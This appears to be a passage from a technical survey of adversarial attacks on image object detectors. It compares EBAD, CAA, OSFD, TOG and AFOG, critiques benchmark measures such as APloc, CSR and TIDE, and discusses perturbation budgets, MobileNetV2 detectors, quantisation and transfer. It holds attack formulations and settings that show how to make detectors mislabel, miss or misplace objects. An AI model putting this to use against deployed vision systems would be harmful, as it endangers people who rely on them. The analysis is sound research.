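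The table shows how these rules apply to one person in an image, assuming that every reported box has a high enough confidence score and that an IoU of 0.4 is valid for ShiftAttack.

| What the detector reports for the person | EBAD with target "dog" | ASC, vanishing task | ASC, mislabelling task | ShiftAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", IoU 0.9 | Success | Failure | Success | Failure |
| "dog", IoU 0.4 | Success | Success | Success | Failure |
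| "person", IoU 0.4 | Failure | Success | Success | Success |
| Nothing | Failure | Success | Success | Failure |

The joint error, a "dog" box with an IoU of 0.4, is a success under three of the four rules, but none of them distinguishes it from every other outcome.

The rates also have different denominators. For vanishing attacks, Chow and colleagues count only objects that the detector found on the clean image. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 objects on clean images and an attack hides 40 of those. The attack has hidden 50% of the detected objects, but 60% of all true objects are now missing, including the 20 that the detector never found.

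Nguyen and colleagues list further obstacles to comparing published results. Researchers test different detectors, use whole datasets or subsets, attack all classes or only some, and allow different numbers of queries. Missing code and incompatible software make it hard to rerun the attacks under equal conditions. Papers also define "mAP" differently. Nguyen and colleagues average it over several IoU thresholds, while Winter and colleagues use the score at 0.5 alone.

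### A common benchmark

Winter and colleagues published a benchmark in February 2026 that removes many of these differences. It tests seven detectors: YOLOv3, YOLOX, FCOS, Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, DETR and DINO. Their backbones are DarkNet-53, CSPNet, ResNet-50 and two versions of the Swin transformer, so none of the results is for MobileNetV2. All the detectors use weights trained on COCO. The test images come from the VOC 2007 test set, whose 20 classes are all in COCO. Every measure uses an IoU threshold of 0.5.

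The benchmark covers four attacks that can change the whole image and have public code. EBAD and CAA are designed to change labels. PhantomSponges adds one universal perturbation to every image to make the detector report objects that aren't there. Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion (OSFD) distorts the detector's internal features to cause errors of no particular type. Winter and colleagues ran each attack with its original default settings, and also ran EBAD and CAA at other strengths.

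The benchmark paper reports finding no recent vanishing attack with public code, and its survey lists no public code for ShiftAttack. The benchmark therefore has no attack designed only to displace boxes. Including one would have been a good test of whether the benchmark's measures can recognise such an attack.

### APloc and CSR

Winter and colleagues supplement mAP with two measures. One of them, APloc, is average precision with all classes merged into one. A dog labelled "cat" still counts as found if its box has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box, so a label flip on its own normally doesn't lower APloc. A displaced box, a missed object or a box drawn where there is no object can lower it.

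The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of true objects that the detector both locates and labels correctly:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\sum_{c=1}^{C} TP_c}{N_{GT}},$$

where $TP_c$ is the number of correct detections of class $c$ and $N_{GT}$ is the number of true objects. For each true object, one takes the most confident detection with an IoU above 0.5 and checks its class.

Winter and colleagues describe CSR as independent of localisation failures, but it isn't. The denominator contains every true object, including those with a displaced box or no box at all. CSR can be split into two factors:

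$$\text{CSR} = \underbrace{\frac{N_{loc}}{N_{GT}}}_{\text{recall ignoring class}} \times \underbrace{\frac{N_{loc,\,cls}}{N_{loc}}}_{\text{accuracy among located objects}}.$$

$N_{loc}$ is the number of objects with a sufficiently overlapping box, and $N_{loc,\,cls}$ is the number of those that also have the right label. Only the label accuracy among located objects is independent of the boxes that failed the overlap test.

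The description of CSR also contains two rules that can disagree. CSR uses the label of the most confident box, yet Winter and colleagues call it equivalent to recall over all objects. Suppose a detector correctly places two boxes on the same dog, one labeled "cat" with a confidence of 0.6 and the other labeled "dog" with 0.5. The dog counts as found under recall, because a correct detection exists, but it has the wrong label if only the most confident box is used. This case is likely in detectors such as SSD, which run NMS separately for each class.

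The same pair of boxes can lower APloc even when both are correctly placed. Once the classes are merged, the detector has two boxes for one object, and the second counts as a false positive. If every object in a test set had such a pair, ranked next to each other, APloc would fall from 100 to about 50.

False positives can also dominate APloc in practice. When OSFD attacks YOLOv3 with a perturbation computed on YOLOv3 itself, APloc falls from 79.6 to 5.2 and CSR from 85.8 to 25.6. A CSR of 25.6 means that about a quarter of the objects still have a well-placed box with the right label. If the other objects had lost their boxes and the detector reported nothing else, APloc would be at least 25. Displaced boxes can lower it further because they count as false positives. If each of the other objects had one displaced box, all ranked above the correct boxes, APloc would be about 7. The reported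 5.2 is even lower, so additional false detections probably contributed to the drop.

The two measures together can still reveal label flips in some cases. Average precision cannot exceed recall, so APloc is a lower limit on the share of objects that the detector locates. Under EBAD with a budget of 30, YOLOv3 has an APloc of 64.1 and a CSR of 42.0. The detector therefore located at least 64.1% of the objects but labelled only 42.0% correctly, so at least 22% had a well-placed box with the wrong label. No similar calculation gives the share of joint errors.

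The published APloc and CSR values for Mask R-CNN are identical to those for FCOS before and after every attack, even though the two detectors' mAP values differ. This is probably a copying error, so these values are unreliable for at least one of the two detectors.

### An example with 100 objects

Suppose a detector correctly finds 100 objects, with one detection each. Attack A gives 50 of them the wrong label and leaves the boxes unchanged. Attack B keeps the labels but moves 50 boxes until their IoU is 0.3. Attack C makes both changes to the same 50 objects.

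| Measure, at an IoU threshold of 0.5 | A: wrong labels | B: moved boxes | C: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall ignoring class | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| CSR | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy among located objects | 50% | 100% | 100% |

CSR is the same for all three attacks, although B changes no labels. Splitting CSR into its two factors distinguishes A from B and C, but not B from C. In both B and C, 50 objects have no box with sufficient overlap, and the measures don't include the labels of the displaced boxes. Neither attack affected the 50 objects that are still located, so their labels are all correct.

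APloc has the same problem. It is 100 under A and between 25 and 50 under B and C, where it depends on the detector's confidence in the displaced boxes but not on their labels.

APloc and CSR therefore can't establish how often an attack causes joint errors, because an attack that only moves boxes can get the same scores as one that moves and relabels them.

### Telling joint errors apart with TIDE

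TIDE solves this problem with a second, lower IoU threshold. A box with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 is too badly placed to count as correct, but close enough to the object for its label to be worth checking. In TIDE's categories, A causes 50 classification errors, B causes 50 localisation errors, and C causes 50 "both" errors.

Earlier tools didn't make this distinction. Bolya and colleagues criticise an older scheme that counts any wrongly labelled box with an IoU above 0.1 as a classification error, even if the box is also badly placed. That scheme would put A and C in the same category.

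Winter and colleagues drew on TIDE but didn't adopt its category for detections with both label and box errors. Applying TIDE to attacked images would count these detections, though the results need careful interpretation.

TIDE also counts the 50 objects in C as missed. It defines an undetected object as missed unless a classification or localisation error accounts for it, and a "both" error doesn't count as either. TIDE therefore reports 50 "both" errors and 50 missed objects for C, although only 50 objects are affected.

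TIDE's main output is also a poor measure of joint errors, because it weights each type of error by the rise in mAP from fixing it. Suppose the 50 spoiled detections are spread evenly over the classes and have lower confidence than all the correct ones. Each attack then leaves an mAP of 50. Correcting the labels in A or the boxes in B would restore it to 100, so those errors have a weight of 50 points. But TIDE deletes joint errors instead of correcting them, and deleting low-ranked false positives doesn't raise average precision, so the joint errors in C have a weight of zero. TIDE fixes missed objects by removing them from the total number of true objects, which raises mAP to 100 here, so the weights make C look like an attack that only hides objects.

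The weights are useful in ordinary evaluation because a confident false positive does more damage than one ranked near the bottom. Bolya and colleagues calculate every weight from the original output, because fixing error types one after another would make the weights depend on the order. However, measuring how often an attack causes joint errors requires counts rather than weights.

Counting boxes isn't enough either, because an attack may leave three wrong boxes around one dog. A count per object can work as follows:

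1. Take only the objects that the detector finds correctly on the clean image.
2. Set aside those that still have a correct detection after the attack.
3. For each remaining object, take the most confident box that has an IoU of at least 0.1 with it and isn't a correct detection of another object.
4. Record whether that box has the wrong label, too little overlap or both. If there is no such box, record a disappearance.

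Each damaged object then appears in exactly one category. Starting from correct detections also removes many errors that the attack did not cause. Bolya and colleagues found that 30 of Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident localisation errors on COCO came from bad annotations, such as ground-truth boxes that were too large. They say confident detections counted as wrong in both class and position are also likely to be annotation mistakes.

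Label and box errors are still hard to separate in crowded scenes. If a "cat" box has an IoU of 0.3 with a dog and 0.2 with a cat beside it, the box could belong to the dog, with the wrong label and position, or to the cat, with only the wrong position. The counts also don't show whether a displaced box came from changed offsets or from changed class scores.

### How large is the perturbation?

Even when the errors are sorted correctly, comparing two attacks is unfair if one changes the image much more than the other. A label attack may cause more errors than a box attack because its perturbation is larger, even if labels are no easier to change than boxes. Winter and colleagues measure the difference between the clean and attacked images in four ways.

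- **L∞** is the largest change to any colour value.
- **L2** is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, so it also reflects how many values changed.
- **SSIM** (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and the relationships between neighbouring pixels. Identical images score 1.
- **LPIPS** (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a trained image classifier, here AlexNet, and measures the distance between their internal features. Identical images score 0.

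L∞ does not measure how much of the image changes. In a colour photograph of 500×375 pixels, changing a single colour value by 50 gives an L∞ of 50 and an L2 of 50. Changing all 562,500 values by 7 gives an L∞ of 7 but an L2 of 5,250.

The meaning of the parameter ε also varies between attacks. In EBAD it limits the total change to each colour value. In CAA it limits each step, so setting it to 10 produces an average L∞ of 43.5. OSFD reaches an L∞ of 7 with ε set to 5. The table gives averages over the VOC 2007 test set, reported by Winter and colleagues.

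| Attack and setting | L∞ | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10.0 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| OSFD, computed on Faster R-CNN | 7.0 | 7,708 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| OSFD, computed on YOLOv3 | 7.0 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| PhantomSponges | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30.0 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
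| EBAD, ε = 50 | 50.0 | 20,282 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

Winter and colleagues use OSFD on YOLOv3 to show that L∞ is a poor measure of what people see. OSFD has a lower L∞ than EBAD at ε = 10 (7 compared with 10), but its LPIPS is nearly twice as high (0.19, or 0.20 in their table, compared with 0.11).

The OSFD figures come from two different versions of the image, which weakens the comparison. OSFD resizes the image before attacking it. Winter and colleagues measured L∞ at the resized resolution and the other three metrics after returning the image to its original size. If no colour value in a 500×375 photograph changes by more than 7, L2 can't exceed 5,250, yet the reported average is 8,256. VOC photographs are at most about 500 pixels on a side, so larger images can't explain the gap. Resizing probably caused much of the difference and may also have raised LPIPS. Measuring LPIPS on clean images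 resized in the same way would show how much of the 0.20 comes from the attack.

Winter and colleagues also suggest that L2 may be the better limit for attacks meant to be hard to see. This more general point doesn't depend on OSFD. CAA at ε = 10 has more than four times the L∞ of EBAD at the same setting, but almost the same SSIM and LPIPS. L2 follows LPIPS much more closely than L∞ does. Across the eight rows, L2 and LPIPS rise together, except that PhantomSponges has a slightly higher L2 than CAA at ε = 30 but a lower LPIPS.

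Judging by eye, they find that perturbations are hardly noticeable at an average LPIPS below 0.2 and leave visible marks above 0.3. They didn't test this with other viewers, and they note that finding a reliable threshold would take a separate study. LPIPS also varies widely between images. For CAA at ε = 30, it averages 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the same setting can produce a perturbation that is almost invisible in one photograph and obvious in another.

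## How vulnerable are MobileNetV2 and other detectors when the attacker has the weights?

An attacker who has the weights and can change each pixel by up to 8 colour levels can bring the mAP of most undefended detectors close to zero. This is probably also true of detectors built on MobileNetV2, but the evidence for them is indirect.

### Results for MobileNet detectors

Neither the main attack papers nor the 2026 benchmark by Winter and colleagues tests SSD or SSDLite with a MobileNetV2 backbone, so they give no scores for it before and after an attack, and no separate rates for its label and box errors. Someone may have published such a test elsewhere.

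The closest result is for MobileNetV1. Chow and colleagues attacked a YOLOv3 detector that had this backbone and an input of 416×416 pixels. They used TOG's untargeted mode with ten steps and a perturbation budget of 8. The detector's mAP on PASCAL VOC fell from 71.84 to 0.43.

They also partly measure label errors with a "misdetection rate", the share of the detector's detections on clean images that get a wrong class under attack while the box still overlaps the original enough. When TOG's mislabelling mode aimed for the least likely class, this rate was close to 100% on all five VOC detectors, although fewer than 80% of objects got the chosen class. An attack can therefore change nearly all of a MobileNetV1 detector's labels while its boxes stay roughly in place. The paper doesn't report a matching rate for displaced boxes.

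The R-AP attack on region proposals provides a second MobileNetV1 result, a fall from 47.1 to 11.0 on COCO with a Faster R-CNN head.

Neither result can replace a test on MobileNetV2. The first MobileNet has depthwise separable convolutions but no inverted residual blocks or shortcuts for the gradient to pass through. YOLOv3 has an objectness score, which SSDLite lacks. A MobileNetV2 detector might respond differently to a very small budget, but it would be unlikely to withstand 8 levels, because SSD with the much larger VGG-16 backbone doesn't.

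### TOG on other detectors

The table shows the mAP after each mode of TOG attack, as reported in the later of the two 2020 papers. All attacks used the same budget and number of steps. The two mislabelling columns are for attacks that target the class with the second-highest score and the class with the lowest score.

| Detector, backbone and input width | Clean | Untargeted | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, second-highest | Mislabelling, lowest |
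|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53, 416 (VOC) | 83.43 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNetV1, 416 (VOC) | 71.84 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| SSD, VGG-16, 300 (VOC) | 76.11 | 0.86 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD, VGG-16, 512 (VOC) | 79.83 | 0.74 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16, 600 (VOC) | 67.37 | 2.64 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |
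| YOLOv3, Darknet-53, 416 (COCO) | 54.16 | 3.52 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 5.43 | 0.76 |

These scores are too low to rank the detectors. Faster R-CNN keeps six times as much mAP as the MobileNetV1 detector under the untargeted attack but less than half as much under the vanishing attack, and both detectors are useless under either attack. A larger input didn't protect SSD, whose scores at 300 and 512 pixels are almost the same. Comparing the detectors would require a weaker attack or a smaller perturbation budget that leaves some of them partly working.

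### AFOG and transformer detectors

The TOG experiments cover only convolutional detectors. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) introduced AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient) and tested it on twelve transformer detectors, again with ten steps and a budget of 8.

AFOG builds the attacked image from two maps, a perturbation $P$ and an attention map $A$:

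$$x' = \Pi_\epsilon(x + A \odot P).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each value of $P$ is multiplied by the corresponding weight in $A$. $P$ starts as random noise within the budget, and every weight in $A$ starts at 1. Each iteration runs the detector and adds a box loss to a class loss. If no true labels are available, the detections on the clean image are used instead. The iteration then updates $P$ by a fixed step along the sign of its gradient, as in PGD, and updates $A$ using a normalised gradient.

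The effect of $A$ follows from the chain rule. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the attacked image, and one ignores the projection,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P} = A \odot g, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = P \odot g.$$

$P$'s steps use only signs, so positive weights in $A$ don't change the direction of those steps. But an update to $A$ that raises the loss increases $A$ where $P$ has the right sign and decreases it where the sign is wrong. A colour value with $P = 3$ and $A = 1.5$ changes by 4.5 levels. With $P = 6$ it would change by 9, which the projection cuts to 8, so attention redistributes the perturbation without exceeding the budget. The paper's equations add the updates but its pseudocode subtracts them, so anyone who reimplements AFOG should check which sign makes the detector worse.

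Besides the general attack, Yahn and colleagues tested a vanishing version, AFOG-V, and a fabrication version, AFOG-F. The table gives mAP on COCO.

| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | AFOG-F | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 39.8 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 | 76.0 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 40.0 |
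| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 47.6 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 47.6 |
| DINO, ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 108.1 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 219.0 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 217.2 |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 241.0 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 228.9 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 1,037.2 |
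| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 218.8 |

AlignDETR and DETA look fairly robust against the general attack, but both collapse under AFOG-V and AFOG-F with the same budget. The general loss was a poor objective for attacking them, as the classification loss was for YOLOv4 on KITTI. The paper's best-known figure, a 37.8-fold reduction in mAP, comes from AFOG-F on AlignDETR, while the general attack's largest reduction is about 14-fold, on ViTDet.

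The attention map strengthens the attack, but the basic iterative attack probably causes most of the drop in mAP. Removing the map weakened the attack by 15.1% on average and by 30.6% at most, on InternImage. If that percentage is relative to the score without attention, InternImage's mAP would have been about 10.5 without the map, compared with 7.3 with it and 56.9 on clean images.

The paper's comparison with earlier attacks makes AFOG look better than it should. Yahn and colleagues report that on Swin-L, AFOG improved by 82.7% on the next strongest attack, which left an mAP of 42.3. But that attack used a surrogate model, while AFOG used the target's own weights. On convolutional detectors, where AFOG is compared with TOG and both use the target's weights, the difference is small. On SSD300, AFOG left an mAP of 0.50 and TOG left 0.86. On YOLOv3, TOG was stronger, leaving 0.56 compared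 with AFOG's 2.28 in the paper's table or 2.62 in its text. AFOG's images are also less similar to the originals, with an SSIM of about 0.79 to 0.80 compared with TOG's 0.86 to 0.88.

AFOG counts an object as successfully attacked if its box has too little overlap or its class is wrong. The results are in mAP, so they don't show how many objects had both errors. When the attack failed on DETR, it usually left the central object intact. In one example, the attention map concentrated on a distant person, and the detector reported many false objects there while still finding the main subject.

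### How damage grows with the budget

A budget of 8 is far more than some detectors can withstand. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more robust version of SSD, but it also reports attacks on an ordinary SSD with a VGG-16 backbone at several budgets. The attacks used 40 PGD steps on either the classification or the localisation loss, and 50 steps for TOG. The table gives the ordinary SSD's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

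| Attack | VOC, ε = 3 | VOC, ε = 5 | KITTI, ε = 1 | KITTI, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 78.7 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| PGD on localisation loss | 2.6 | 1.7 | 27.5 | 7.0 |
| TOG fabrication | 1.9 | 0.7 | 21.1 | 5.7 |
| TOG vanishing | 2.2 | 0.9 | 32.7 | 1.6 |
| TOG mislabelling | 1.2 | 0.5 | 34.8 | 13.4 |

Here ε limits the L2 size of the perturbation, with colour values between 0 and 1, so the budgets aren't on the same scale as TOG's. A 300×300 image has 270,000 colour values. If an L2 perturbation of 3 is spread evenly over them, each changes by

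$$255 \times \frac{3}{\sqrt{270{,}000}} \approx 1.5 \text{ levels}.$$

A perturbation that changed every value by 8 levels would have an L2 size of about 16. The SSD lost almost all its mAP to a perturbation with less than a fifth of that L2 size. This agrees with Zhang and Wang's finding that a budget of 2 levels was enough to ruin their SSD.

The KITTI images were 1,024 pixels square, so the same calculation gives 0.14 levels for ε = 1 and 0.43 for ε = 3. Rounding to whole colour values would erase an evenly spread perturbation of that size. A real attack can concentrate its changes on fewer pixels, but the scores may still understate how well the detectors would do on images saved in an 8-bit format.

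The KITTI results also show that the most damaging attack depends on the perturbation budget. The localisation attack does more damage than the vanishing attack at ε = 1 but less at ε = 3. Comparing attacks on labels and boxes at a single budget could therefore easily be misleading.

The detection head matters too. Lébé and colleagues attacked FCOS, also with a VGG backbone, on the same KITTI data. Its clean mAP was close to SSD's (78.7 against 79.8), but at ε = 1 it fell only to 66.7 under TOG mislabelling and 57.5 under vanishing, while SSD's fell to 34.8 and 32.7. FCOS also has a feature pyramid, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the head, but it suggests that two MobileNetV2 detectors with different heads could differ considerably at small budgets.

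FCOS's advantage didn't hold for every attack on LARD, a dataset of simulated landing approaches in which the detector only has to find runways. With ε = 1, the vanishing attack left FCOS with an mAP of 5.2 and SSD with 16.0. The paper gives no DAG or mislabelling results for LARD, presumably because a detector with one class has no other label to assign. Attacking the localisation loss reduced FCOS's mAP from 96.5 to 2.2, while attacking the classification loss reduced it to 16.0. The runways are very small, which makes their boxes easy to displace. If a box is 10 pixels wide, a sideways shift of 4 pixels lowers its IoU to 0.43. The attack may instead have made the detector miss some of the runways.

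### Comparison with random noise

Random noise of the same size does far less damage, because most of its effects cancel out. In the linear estimate used for FGSM, a perturbation aligned with the gradient raises the loss by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. If each colour value instead moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, the typical change in the loss is $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. With $n$ colour values whose gradients are all the same size, the ratio is

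$$\frac{\epsilon\|g\|_1}{\epsilon\|g\|_2} = \sqrt{n}.$$

For the 307,200 colour values of a 320×320 image, this ratio is about 554. Uneven gradients in real models lower it, and the linear estimate fails for larger changes, but the gap remains large. The estimate fits the R-AP and DAG experiments, where random noise and a shuffled perturbation did almost no damage.

A full comparison would increase the strength of the attack and the noise together. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to test a method for recognising attacked images. It runs TOG's four modes, Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise at seven strengths from 0.25 to 16. Before any attack or noise, the undefended Faster R-CNN has an average precision of 41.0 on VOC and 32.8 on the driving dataset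 BDD100K, and the undefended DETR has 47.5 on VOC and 26.7 on BDD100K. These scores are averages over ten IoU thresholds, so they look low beside the SSD scores from *LipSSD*.

The same paper compares random noise with PGD on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. On street scenes, Gaussian noise up to a strength of 2 and salt-and-pepper noise up to 4 had almost no effect, while the most damaging PGD attack left only 2.7% of the clean score. That network used the paper's own output coding and doesn't predict boxes, so the figures support the general pattern that PGD does more damage than random noise, but they don't apply to an ordinary detector.

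### Are small networks easier to attack?

Testing this claim requires two detectors that differ in size but have the same head, training data, input resolution and clean accuracy. The attacks on both must also use the same budget and number of steps. None of the experiments above meets all these conditions, and those that come closest don't support the claim.

Clean accuracy is the hardest condition to meet. A less accurate detector often has smaller margins between its class scores. If "dog" leads "cat" by 0.4 instead of 0.8, half the perturbation budget is enough to flip the label, even if pixel changes affect both networks equally. Differences in accuracy can also make the more accurate detector look more vulnerable, because it finds more of the difficult objects and may lose those first. One could reduce both problems by comparing only objects that both detectors find with similar confidence,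 and recording the smallest budget that flips each label or displaces each box.

The two YOLOv3 models allow a nearly fair comparison, since Chow and colleagues gave them the same detection algorithm, data and input size. The MobileNetV1 version is smaller and less accurate than the Darknet-53 version. Their scores under the ordinary attacks are too close to zero to compare, but *TOG* also tests a universal perturbation, which is weaker because it has to work on every image. This perturbation lowered the MobileNetV1 detector's score from 72.51 to 20.44 (28% of its clean score) and the Darknet-53 detector's from 83.43 to 14.16 (17%).

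The smaller network also kept more of its clean score when they resized the attacked images. They computed perturbations for an input of 416 pixels and then ran each detector at 352, where the MobileNetV1 detector kept 48% of its clean score and the Darknet-53 detector kept 31%. The MobileNetV1 detector also kept more at 384, 448 and 480 pixels. These tests partly measure how well a perturbation survives a change of image or size, so they don't prove that MobileNetV1 is more robust. But the results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that small networks fail first.

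The R-AP results are similarly mixed. With the same kind of Faster R-CNN head on COCO, the detector with ResNet-50 kept 18% of its mAP and those with the two deeper ResNets kept about 27%, which fits the claim. But the detector with MobileNetV1, the smallest of these networks, kept 23%, more than those with ResNet-50 or VGG-16 (9%).

AFOG's results don't settle the question either. EVA, the largest of the DINO models, kept 20% of its clean score, and the smallest, with a ResNet-50 backbone, kept 11%. But ViTDet has more than twice as many parameters as the ResNet-50 model and kept only 7%. ConvNeXt and Swin-L are almost the same size but kept 7% and 13%. The backbone's design and training may matter more than its size. The smallest detector tested has 39.8 million parameters, about nine times as many as MobileNetV2 with SSDLite, so applying any trend to MobileNetV2 would be a guess.

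Small networks take less computing time to attack. On the same graphics card, TOG took 0.59 seconds per image for YOLOv3 with MobileNetV1 and 0.98 with Darknet-53. AFOG took about 1.5 seconds on the smallest DETR and 54 seconds on EVA.

### Quantised weights

Many MobileNetV2 detectors run on phones and other small devices, which often use quantised networks that store weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. But the attack experiments described so far don't report how quantisation changes label or box errors. *TOG* presents its attacks as a threat to edge devices, such as a Raspberry Pi with an accelerator, but Chow and colleagues ran them all on a desktop graphics card.

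Many perturbations would probably still work after quantisation. If a layer's weights run from −1 to 1 and are stored in 256 steps, rounding changes each weight by at most about 0.004. The quantised detector then computes nearly the same function as the original, so an attacker can compute the perturbation on the floating-point version and use it on the quantised one. An attack that barely succeeds is less reliable. For the 100-pixel box in the earlier example, a shift of 34 pixels gives an IoU of 0.49, and a rounding error that moves the box back by one pixel would make it count as correct again.

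Attacking the quantised network directly can also make it seem more robust than it is. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary backpropagation gives PGD no useful direction, and a low success rate might mean only that the gradient was uninformative. An attacker can avoid this by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient, and a fair test of a quantised MobileNetV2 detector would have to do the same.

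## Do the perturbations work on other detectors and datasets?

A perturbation computed on one detector often damages others too, but general disruption transfers much better than a change to a chosen label. In the 2026 benchmark by Winter and colleagues, an attack on internal features removed at least 84% of the mAP of five detectors not used to compute it. Two label attacks removed between 4% and 55% of the mAP of detectors not used to compute them. There is much less evidence about detectors trained on different datasets.

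### Three designs for transfer

A perturbation may exploit peculiarities of one model's weights that other models don't share. One remedy is to attack several surrogates at once. Nguyen and colleagues write the combined loss for $M$ surrogates as

$$L(x+\delta) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m L_m(x+\delta), \qquad \alpha_m > 0, \quad \sum_m \alpha_m = 1,$$

where $L_m$ is the attack loss on surrogate $m$ and $\alpha_m$ is its weight. Minimising the sum favours pixel changes that work on several models, and these have a better chance of working on an unseen one.

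Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021) argue in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* that the detection of one object often depends on the others around it. Their attack, CAA, combines an ensemble of surrogates with statistics on which classes appear together, and at what relative positions and sizes. It identifies "helper objects" that usually accompany the object under attack and changes their labels as well. For example, a detector might be more likely to mislabel a car on a road as a boat if the vehicles beside it are also mislabeled as boats. The paper reports gains of up to 20 percentage points over earlier methods on VOC and COCO.

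EBAD also aims for a chosen label, but it concentrates on the weights $\alpha_m$. Different detectors have losses on different scales. If one surrogate's loss is 20 and another's is 2, equal weights let the first dominate, whereas weights of 1/11 and 10/11 make both contribute about 1.8. Cai and colleagues found that normalising the weights was critical to EBAD's success and that adapting them to the target model helped further. EBAD computes a perturbation on the surrogates, sends the image to the target, reads the target's loss and adjusts the attack, repeating until the target makes the desired mistake. Because the weights add up to 1, an attack with two surrogates has only one number to tune through queries, whereas a direct search would have to tune hundreds of thousands of colour values.

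EBAD needs the target's loss, so Winter and colleagues call it a grey-box attack. CAA needs no feedback from the target.

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents OSFD, an attack that suppresses the backbone features that respond to objects and amplifies those around the objects' boundaries. The aim is to make other detectors confuse objects with background, without choosing a specific label. OSFD also transforms the image while computing the perturbation, which should make the perturbation less dependent on one exact version of the image.

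A parameter $k$ controls how strongly OSFD amplifies features. When Winter and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 using its own weights, raising $k$ from 1 to 3 lowered the mAP under attack from 20.2 to 6.6. Detectors trained on the same images probably learn similar features for the same objects, even if their heads differ. That would explain why attacking features transfers better than attacking the boundary between two particular classes.

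### General damage transfers better than label changes

The benchmark tests CAA, EBAD and OSFD on COCO-trained detectors with images from VOC 2007. It leaves out TOG, whose perturbations transferred poorly even between two implementations of YOLOv3. CAA and EBAD used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, and EBAD also used one of the two as the model it queried. So only the results on the other five detectors show how well these two attacks transfer. OSFD used one surrogate at a time.

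The table shows the percentage of clean mAP that each attack removed. A dagger marks detectors that the attack used as surrogates.

| Detector and backbone | Clean mAP | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 30, querying YOLOv3 | OSFD on YOLOv3 | OSFD on Faster R-CNN | OSFD on Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 75.8 | 92.1† | 74.5† | 91.3† | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
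| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 95.7† | 72.5† | 90.7 | 95.7† | 89.8 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4† |
| YOLOX, CSPNet | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

OSFD perturbations computed on YOLOv3 do about as much damage to FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DETR as to YOLOv3 itself. OSFD's images have a lower LPIPS than those of CAA or EBAD at these settings, so a larger perturbation doesn't explain this result.

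EBAD and CAA differ by less than 2.5 points on each of the five unseen detectors. Winter and colleagues say that EBAD transfers better and cite the results on YOLOX, but CAA did slightly more damage to FCOS and DETR. The attacks differ more clearly in computing time. On the same graphics card, EBAD took 17 seconds per image, OSFD took 44 and CAA took 84.

The next table uses the benchmark's other measures to show more about what kind of damage transfers. Each cell gives the percentage fall in CSR, then the percentage fall in APloc, which ignores labels. The table omits FCOS and Mask R-CNN because of the probable copying error in their values.

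| Detector | CAA | EBAD, querying YOLOv3 | OSFD on YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 67.8 / 52.1 | 51.0 / 19.5 | 70.2 / 93.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 80.7 / 59.7 | 52.9 / 21.3 | 66.0 / 95.2 |
| DETR | 28.7 / 35.2 | 34.3 / 20.1 | 66.7 / 93.9 |
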